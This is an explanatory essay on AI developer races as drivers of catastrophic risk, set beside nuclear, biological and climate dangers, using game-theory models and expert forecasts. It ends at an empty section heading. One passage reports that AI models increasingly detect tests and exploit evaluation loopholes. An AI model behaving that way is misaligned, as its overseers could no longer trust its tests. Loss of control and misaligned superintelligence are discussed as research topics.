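# Competition and coordination failure among AI developers as causes of catastrophic risk

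## What the claim says and the ideas needed to test it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Many researchers and some politicians count it among the dangers to civilisation, along with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and environmental collapse. In 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reprinted in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie, 2025). In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* up to 20 years in prison for anyone who defies a ban on building superintelligence. They likened that penalty to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

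People who draw this comparison often add that AI is harder to manage than the older dangers, because its developers compete to build it and cannot agree to slow down. The full claim contains four parts:

1. Superintelligence belongs in the same class of danger as nuclear, biological and environmental catastrophe.
2. Developers are racing.
3. Racing raises the chance of catastrophe.
4. Coordination is harder for AI than for the other three dangers.

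Each part of the claim can be true while others are false. Superintelligence could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons even if one cautious laboratory led the field by a decade and there were no race. Companies could race hard to build products that are too weak to kill anyone. Coordination over AI could be very difficult but no harder than it was for two hostile superpowers with nuclear arsenals.

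### Catastrophe, superintelligence and racing

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would do serious harm to people across the world. Thresholds for that harm vary widely. Grey and Segerie call an event catastrophic if it affects about 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people, but still allows recovery. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets the threshold at 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, uses more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (text in the AGORA archive, 2025, *California SB 53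 September 2025*).

These differences matter when interpreting a probability. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave competition among developers a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. But one severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the figure is little help in estimating the chance of losing a tenth of humanity.

An existential risk is even more serious because it threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual reason for treating it separately is that nobody can learn from the failure and do better next time.

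Definitions of the technology vary too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The bill by Sanders and Casar applies the word "superintelligence" to any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording arguably covers systems already in use, and a warning about those systems differs from a warning about machines far more capable than any human.

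A frontier developer is a company or state project building the most capable AI models of its time. The Californian law, in AGORA's text, counts anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, since better methods can produce a leading model with less of it. The law therefore requires a yearly review of the definition.

Whether these developers are racing depends on how a race is defined. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's strict definition, an actor races when it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before others. They argued in mid-2025 that no such race was under way because governments were investing relatively little, talent still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run them. A looser definition requires only that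 each developer gain by being ahead and so have reason to trade safety for speed. Ordinary commercial rivalry can meet this definition, so competition could be reducing safety even if there is no race in the strict sense.

Definitions of "loss of control" also vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition because it excludes lesser mishaps. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a wider one, covering autonomous systems whose objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override, and cites two security incidents of July 2026 as examples. An episode that operators can contain would meet the wider definition but not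 the narrower one, and only the narrower one puts loss of control on the scale of a global catastrophe.

### Externalities and coordination failure

Companies usually have an incentive to make their products safe, because buyers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. This incentive is weaker when there is an externality, meaning harm that falls on others and that the decision-maker therefore ignores. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen cars for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Catastrophes widen the gap between the harm a company causes and the loss it bears, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $100 trillion of harm would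 bear at most a hundredth of the loss.

A coordination failure is an outcome worse for every party than one they could have reached together. It differs from an externality, and either can occur without the other. Askell and colleagues point out that companies in a price war fail to coordinate, but their customers benefit. AI developers could coordinate perfectly and still accept more risk than the public would, since much of the harm would fall on people outside the group. An agreement among developers would therefore reduce risk only as far as their own interests justify.

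### Two games with different remedies

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the problem. In both, two developers each choose whether to take care or race. The first number in each cell ranks the outcome for developer A, and the second ranks it for developer B. Higher numbers are better.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B takes care | B races |
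|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B takes care, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by taking care. If B races, A earns 2 by racing and 1 by taking care. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B. So both race and earn 2 each, though they would have earned 3 each if both had taken care. Both racing is the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

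Trust between A and B cannot solve this problem. Suppose A thinks B will take care with probability p. A's average payoff from taking care is then 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and its average payoff from racing is 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Racing is better by exactly 1 for every value of p, even when A is certain that B will take care. Enforcement helps because it changes the payoffs. A penalty larger than 1 for racing makes care the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 2.

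The assurance game, or stag hunt:

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers to take care if B does, since 4 is more than 3, and to race if B races, since 2 is more than 1. Mutual care and mutual racing are both equilibria. Care now earns an average of 1 + 3p and racing earns 2 + p, so care is the better choice when p exceeds one half. No penalty is needed if each side has enough information about the other, such as inspections or published test results, to believe that the other is more likely to take care than to race.

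That can still be hard to achieve when there are many developers. Suppose one developer racing is enough to spoil the outcome for the rest, and a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of taking care. The chance that all five take care is only about one in three, which is below the threshold.

Askell and colleagues explain that rivals who meet repeatedly can punish a defector later, and that this threat can give a repeated prisoner's dilemma payoffs more like those of an assurance game. They add that very fast AI progress would weaken the effect, because a short contest leaves little time for punishment.

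Researchers disagree about which of the games describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts, but this is a design choice, not a finding about real developers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing. In that game, each side gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, to reflect the added risk of catastrophe, and the lone racer's payoff to 3, because being first may not bring lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

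The revised numbers do not quite produce an assurance game. A developer gets 3 from either racing or restraint if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraint. Restraint is therefore never the better choice, and it is equally good only if the developer is certain that its rival will hold back. A true assurance game requires mutual restraint to have a higher payoff than winning alone. For that, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on a further argument that cooperation brings large benefits of its own.

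A third possibility is that developers face no dilemma. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. With no risk of disaster, both would score more by racing. The dilemma comes from risk that builds up over the whole contest. A player in an always-safe pair can expect 59 points, while a player in an always-unsafe pair can expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety therefore gives the higher expected score once the chance of disaster passes about 13%. Two developers who put the risk below that level would see no reason to coordinate, even if everyone else was alarmed.

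### From competition to catastrophe

The basic mechanism is a race to the bottom. One company cuts its safety spending to move faster, which improves its chances of finishing ahead of its rivals, so they cut theirs to catch up. In Askell and colleagues' account, the companies end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier systems. During the race, competition can reduce testing, speed up deployment, increase secrecy and leave less time for safety research.

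Safety testing is the easiest step to shorten. Grey and Segerie expect that when one developer announces a breakthrough, competitors will respond with their own releases and cut planned safety evaluations short. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Even a full test may therefore miss a dangerous capability, and shortening tests loses more than it once would have.

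Earlier deployment then puts less-tested systems into use before other safeguards exist. Grey and Segerie compare this with automated trading, which spread through financial markets before they had adequate circuit breakers (rules that halt trading in a crash), and contributed to sudden price collapses.

Racing also gives each developer a reason to hide its research from competitors. Secrecy makes public oversight harder, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. The assurance game illustrates a second problem, which is that rivals who cannot see each other's precautions have less reason to trust each other and may race out of fear.

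The effect on safety research is more contested. Defenders of speed argue that slowing AI would slow safety research too, because researchers need advanced models to study and those models can do safety research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development runs twice as fast, each generation of models is available for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it, so less safety work gets done at every level of capability. They assume that safety work does not speed up enough to compensate. If AI systems come to do most research, the outcome will depend on how much of their labour developers assign to safety, and fierce competition pushes developers to assign more of it to capabilities.

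An unsafe system can cause a catastrophe only if it is powerful enough to do harm on that scale, either because people lose control of it or because they misuse it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a catastrophe could happen without any fault in the technology, because a state that expects a rival to gain total dominance through AI might start a war to prevent it.

Competition does not always start the sequence either. Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market first, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attributed this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which together maintain a minimum standard. They expected those forces to be weaker for AI, because buyers and regulators struggle to judge how risky a model is and because much of the harm would fall on third parties. They also conceded that being first may be worth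 little in AI, which would make the pressure to neglect safety mild. AI law has become stricter since 2019, but it is still less strict than drug regulation. The Californian act, as recorded in AGORA, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical incidents, generally within 15 days, but does not require them to get approval before releasing a model.

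### The evidence for each part

Lists of risks and expert surveys mainly help to judge whether superintelligence belongs with nuclear, biological and environmental catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues caution that their survey percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Evidence on whether developers are racing has to come from how companies have behaved and from relations between the United States and China. Formal models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), can show that racing raises the danger under stated assumptions, and experiments can test whether people choose as the models predict, though only for small stakes. Comparing how hard coordination is requires the history of earlier agreements on weapons, disease and the environment, along with the 2026 attempt to slow AI development, which is the closest thing so far to a direct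 test. None of this evidence includes an observed catastrophe from superintelligence, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

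## How superintelligence is classed with nuclear, biological and environmental risks

Many lists of risks put AI beside nuclear war, but their compilers use different criteria. Some classify risks by how bad the outcome could be, some by how likely it is, and some by who would cause it and why. A risk can meet one criterion but not another, so readers can learn little from AI's place on a list unless they know which criterion the compilers used.

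### Severity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, and include permanent ruin as well as extinction. Bostrom later extended scope to run from one person to all future generations, in a version of the grid that Grey and Segerie reproduce. This explains much of the weight he gives to extinction, since the loss then includes everyone who would have lived afterwards.

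One technology can produce scenarios in several cells of the grid. Bostrom counts an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia as an existential risk because humanity might not survive it, but he does not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. He classes moderate global warming as endurable and runaway warming, of the kind that may have happened on Venus, as terminal. His existential risks also include a virus engineered to combine long latency with high mortality, and a superintelligence with badly chosen goals. He imagined one that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

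Bostrom also ranked eleven routes to sudden extinction by rough probability, as a starting point for discussion. Nuclear war came second, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living third, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, engineered pathogens fifth and runaway warming last. He left out hazards he thought too unlikely to cause a terminal global disaster, such as supervolcanoes and solar flares. He kept particle accelerator accidents, though they seemed impossible under the best physical theories of the time. Superintelligence therefore easily meets the test of severity, as do some very unlikely hazards.

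### Who would cause the harm, and why

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what kind of technology would devastate civilisation by default. He assumed a world much like the present one, where states cannot stop every dangerous individual, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and a few people would choose to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom and Ćirković had proposed a far lower threshold for a global catastrophe in 2011, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to *Extinction of the human species*.

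His four types differ in who does the damage, and so in what could prevent it:

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's illustration | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hidden hazard that even well-coordinated actors would miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before use |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups who can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
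| 2a | A few powerful actors with incentives to cause or risk mass destruction | A nuclear stand-off in which striking first is safe | Effective global governance |
| 2b | Very many actors with incentives to do slight damage each | Global warming far worse than the real one | Global governance, with enforcement by each state |

An easily made pathogen belongs to type 1, nuclear weapons to type 2a and climate change to type 2b. Bostrom deliberately made his nuclear and climate scenarios worse than reality. In reality, both superpowers had forces by the mid-1960s that could survive a first strike, which made striking first much less attractive. His climate scenario has warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. The typology therefore shows how each danger works but does not establish that existing nuclear arsenals or expected warming would devastate civilisation by default.

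Bostrom placed a race to superintelligence in type 2a. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks, so each developer has a reason to gamble even though none wants a disaster. He compared this to a hypothetical in which the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and had needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait but feared that Germany would go ahead.

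The boundary between types 0 and 2a is important to the claim about competition because Bostrom reserves type 0 for disasters that the key actors would have caused even if they had coordinated, because they misjudged the danger. Superintelligence could cause such a disaster if every expert wrongly believed that a system was safe, since even a single worldwide project with no rivals would then launch it. An agreement among developers would help only if it bought enough time for someone to find the mistake. AI could also produce a type 1 danger if an open-weight model enabled a small group to make a pathogen. An agreement among the leading developers would do little about copies of the model already in circulation.

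Bostrom left open whether any technology will be this destructive. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this sense and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

### What governments and public bodies list

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, brought the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to a wide public in a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which is good evidence that prominent people in the field took the danger seriously. The statement did not mention climate change or give a criterion for grouping these risks. It also gave no probability of extinction, so readers cannot judge from it how large the danger is.

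The US Congress had already put AI on an official list. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, orders the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. Congress defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction alone, a narrower definition than Bostrom's. Its definition of global catastrophic risk, quoted in AEI's *Global Existential Risks*, covers events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale.

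In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), Willis, Narayanan and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, compared AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. An event that killed relatively few people could therefore still count as a catastrophe if it brought society to a halt.

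The quality of evidence varied greatly among the four dangers that matter here:

- **Nuclear war:** Researchers understand the direct effects well, but estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%.
- **Climate change:** Warming of 2°C is likely, though catastrophic only locally or regionally. Willis and colleagues report a chance of less than 1% for warming above 4°C, which could be catastrophic worldwide.
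- **Pandemics:** There is strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence on laboratory accidents or deliberately engineered pathogens.
- **AI:** The likelihood of catastrophe is "deeply uncertain", with little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling.

Willis and colleagues judged that nuclear, pandemic, climate and AI risk would all rise over the next decade, but they could not say with any confidence how much AI risk would rise. They gave no response and recovery measures for AI, because nobody knows enough about how an AI catastrophe would unfold, though they gave some for each of the other five hazards, including supervolcanoes. As with engineered pandemics, there is thus a lack of evidence about how likely a superintelligence catastrophe is, and superintelligence is harder to plan for.

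The British government's 2023 National Risk Register set out worst-case scenarios for acute risks, such as pandemics and attacks with nuclear materials, but classed AI as a chronic risk, a continuing pressure that weakens the country over time. That category suits disinformation or lost competitiveness better than a sudden loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, covers only AI, so it does not rank AI against other dangers. It groups AI risks by cause, with biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

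The Doomsday Clock is the best-known public list of this kind. A board of experts sets it each year to show how close the world is to catastrophe. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board set the clock closer to midnight than ever before and named nuclear, climatic, biological and AI dangers among its reasons. The AI dangers it described were unreliable language models, military use, help with designing pathogens, and disinformation, but not superintelligence. A public body that lists AI as a risk may therefore mean systems far less capable than superintelligence.

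### Estimates of how likely each catastrophe is

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various risks would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put it at 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His total for all risks was 1 in 6. By his estimates, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, partly because a war that killed billions but allowed civilisation to recover would not count as one.

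Ord presented these figures as personal judgements of the right order of magnitude. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he asked readers not to take them as objective or precise. *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that their size still matters, because Ord's thesis is that humanity is in a short period of uniquely high risk. AI and engineered pandemics account for most of his total, so the thesis depends heavily on two dangers for which there is little direct evidence.

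The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Over several months, participants explained their forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows the median chance that each group gave to each event by 2100.

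| Cause | Extinction: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Catastrophe: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 8% | 4% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Their ranking of the two risks therefore depends on the threshold used. The specialists' estimates were highest for AI on both measures, but each group of specialists judged its own subject, so the estimates for different risks come from different people.

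Specialists were more worried than superforecasters about all three causes. Their risk estimates were about eight times higher for extinction from AI and a hundred times higher for engineered pathogens, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. This may be because specialists know more, or because people who fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it.

In one of the shorter-term forecasts, the superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more, which weakens any low estimate of danger that relied on slow progress. But someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that people will keep it under control.

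AI researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 published researchers. Respondents gave a median chance of 5% that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%, although the second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely. The 2026 panel of 272 experts used a far lower threshold for catastrophe, so its percentages are not comparable with those in the table.

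Such estimates can show what informed people believe and how much they disagree, but nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions. For this reason, Willis and colleagues chose not to compare the six hazards mainly by probability. The hazards also arise from such different processes that a single number would leave out more than it conveyed. They expected to have low confidence in any probability for very new risks, including probabilities produced by expert panels.

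Even a low estimate of the risk keeps AI on the list. In a population of 8 billion, a 0.38% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 30 million lives. The least worried group in the tournament still ranked AI above the other two causes of extinction.

### Why a race is a driver of risk

In *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), published by the UN disaster agency UNDRR, researchers working with the agency and the International Science Council distinguish hazards from drivers. A hazard is an event or process that does the damage, such as a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI. A driver is a condition that makes hazards more likely or more severe. A race among AI developers is a driver because it kills people only if it leads to some further event.

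Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe gave the best-known version of this argument for AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Discussions of risk usually attribute harm to accidents or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that this directs attention to the last step in a chain of causes, and added a third category, structural risk, for the earlier pressures that shape people's choices. One of their examples was the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, an accident with a technical cause that competition helps to explain. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in time to stop, but engineers had disabled the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles.

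Several lists of risks separate the risks themselves from the conditions that affect them. Grey and Segerie treat races and failures of collective action as "risk amplifiers", separate from misuse, misaligned AI and the wider social effects of AI. Willis and colleagues include the maturity of global governance and coordination among four factors that determine how all the risks change. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the rise of nationalistic autocracy a "threat accelerant" because it makes cooperation on nuclear, climate and technological dangers harder, but does not consider it an existential threat in itself.

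Treating competition among AI developers as a separate hazard leads to double counting. The 2026 expert panel estimated the probability that such competition would cause catastrophic harm. If competition led a company to release an unsafe model that caused a disaster, the same disaster would also count as a failure of the model, so adding the two probabilities would overstate the danger.

A driver's contribution is the difference between the probability of catastrophe with it and without it. Ord applied this method to war between great powers, guessing that about a tenth of existential risk this century would disappear if people could be sure that no such war would occur. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points, many times the 0.1% he assigned to nuclear war as a direct cause. A driver can therefore add more risk than some of the hazards on the list.

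Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% with a race between developers and 6% without one. The race then adds 4 percentage points, which the 10% already includes. The tournament and the survey of AI researchers collected estimates of only the overall chance, so even a very high estimate would not show how much of the risk comes from racing.

### Where the classes overlap

AI can also make the older dangers worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) warns that increasingly capable systems could help spread chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Willis and colleagues likewise list the amplification of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change among AI's most significant consequences.

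One way AI could contribute to a nuclear catastrophe is by influencing the decision to fire. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* reports that the head of US Strategic Command has said a human will always make the final decision on nuclear use, but that AI may form part of the systems that advise on it. A commander who depends heavily on a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect may have little basis for overruling it, especially with only minutes to decide.

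AI could also make nuclear deterrence less stable even if it had no role in command. Deterrence works because each side expects enough of its enemy's weapons to survive a first strike to retaliate. Bostrom notes that advances in sensors, data processing, AI and drones threaten the survival of these weapons, especially in small and unsophisticated arsenals. If AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, the real world would move closer to the stand-off he imagines, in which striking first is safe.

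The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The biosecurity outlook* describes AI tools that people could use to design new biological threats or gain easier access to known agents. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) count misuse of AI for biological weapons among AI catastrophes, along with cyberattacks and loss of human control. A pandemic caused by an AI-designed pathogen could therefore appear under "AI" in one list and "engineered pandemics" in another.

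This overlap makes it difficult to compare separate odds for AI and the other dangers. It also means that AI can increase nuclear and biological risks while being a possible hazard itself. AI does not have to be superintelligent to increase those risks, and it can also reduce them, for instance by speeding up vaccine development.

### The objection that AI is a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that superintelligence is a useful basis for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to test new systems, change how they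 work and satisfy regulators. They therefore argue that a sudden advance in AI research would not bring an equally sudden increase in power over the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people became powerful mainly through tools and institutions, and can use AI itself to monitor and restrain other AI. They expect the competitive pressure to cut corners to vary by industry, and want regulators to address it industry by industry. In self-driving cars, for example, they note that companies with poor safety records fell behind more careful ones. They also warn that classing AI with nuclear weapons encourages governments to restrict the technology to a few organisations, whose failure would then do more harm.

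Some critics object instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Willis and colleagues quote a *Nature* editorial that compared the idea to a magician's sleight of hand, and the researcher Joy Buolamwini, who holds that AI systems already causing harm are more dangerous than hypothetical ones. This argument is about priorities and leaves open how large the future danger is. Willis and colleagues suggest examining whether work on catastrophic risk interferes with policies on current harms.

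*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that professionals already use AI without waiting for their institutions to approve it. Slow adoption also offers little protection against criminals or terrorists, who don't need a regulator's permission. It doesn't restrain AI developers that use their own models for research either, since they can use a new model immediately. AI capabilities have grown considerably since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025. This weakens any reassurance that depended on AI staying close to human ability, but it does not refute their point about adoption.

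If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the risk from superintelligence would remain severe in principle but become much less likely, and AI could still worsen nuclear and biological dangers. Their argument depends heavily on whether institutions adopt AI cautiously where errors could be catastrophic. Self-driving cars offer some support for their view, but military use offers less. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the United States, Russia and China are all building AI into their defence sectors despite the dangers. No outside regulator can withhold approval for military use, and each state is watching its rivals.

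## Models of a single contest: why rivals give up safety

Competing developers can give up safety even if they all fear a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of how this happens, and many later models build on it or respond to it. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides once how careful to be, and the fastest team wins.

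### How much safety a leader can afford

A team's capability, c, reflects its skill and resources. Its safety level, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish.

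Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is the team's enmity, the loss it feels when a rival wins safely. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without letting the other team overtake it. Its limit follows in four steps:

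1. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up has to make up the gap D by cutting its own safety to just below s − D.
2. If the runner-up overtakes, it succeeds with a probability of about s − D, so that is its payoff.
3. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up gets (1 − e)s.
4. Overtaking does not pay if s − D is at most (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

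The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e exceeds 1. With D = 0.3 and enmity e = 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

If two teams are equally capable, neither has a lead that would let it take precautions and stay ahead, so with any enmity between them they take none and disaster is certain. Both would prefer an even chance of winning with full precautions, but if both were that careful, each would gain by being slightly less so, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

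Teams can lower their enmity by agreeing in advance to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose each team pledges half and values a dollar given to those causes at 60 cents. With D = 0.3 and e = 1, the pledge reduces effective enmity from 1 to 0.625 and the chance of disaster from 70% to 52%. But the teams have to believe the pledge, and a winner with very powerful AI might be able to break it.

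### The number of teams and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities are random, spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, teams differ greatly in capability and can gain little by skimping on safety. If μ is small, skimping can easily decide the race. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 0.5, two teams | μ = 0.5, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
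|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 78% | 86% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that gives up safety may be doing so in a race it would have won anyway. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as teams are added. This is why five teams are slightly safer than two in one pair of columns. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from a close contest between the leading teams, which is more likely when there are more teams.

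*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states, so the state with the higher score does not always win. A parameter, m, sets how much a small advantage matters. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. When m is low, luck matters more and a state gains little by cutting corners on safety, so risk usually rises with m. In the paper's main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

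Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. Secrecy increased as success seemed more likely. A race to superintelligence could also become more dangerous near its end, when developers can see what an extra month of work would bring.

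A state may also take risks because it wrongly believes it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the United States in the late 1950s, when the Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and the country built its own quickly. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is better evidence about mistaken beliefs than about safety, since the figures don't show whether precautions were neglected.

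Publishing a safety warning can also reveal how far a developer has got. In Ding's (2026) model, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, a laboratory can publish proof that its AI has a dangerous capability. The proof helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, so a rival may speed up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this and warn less often. If a laboratory gains from a warning only by preventing an accident, it keeps quiet whenever a warning would do more harm than good, so voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk of an accident. If warnings are subsidised, this reduction is no longer guaranteed.

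### Copying whoever wins

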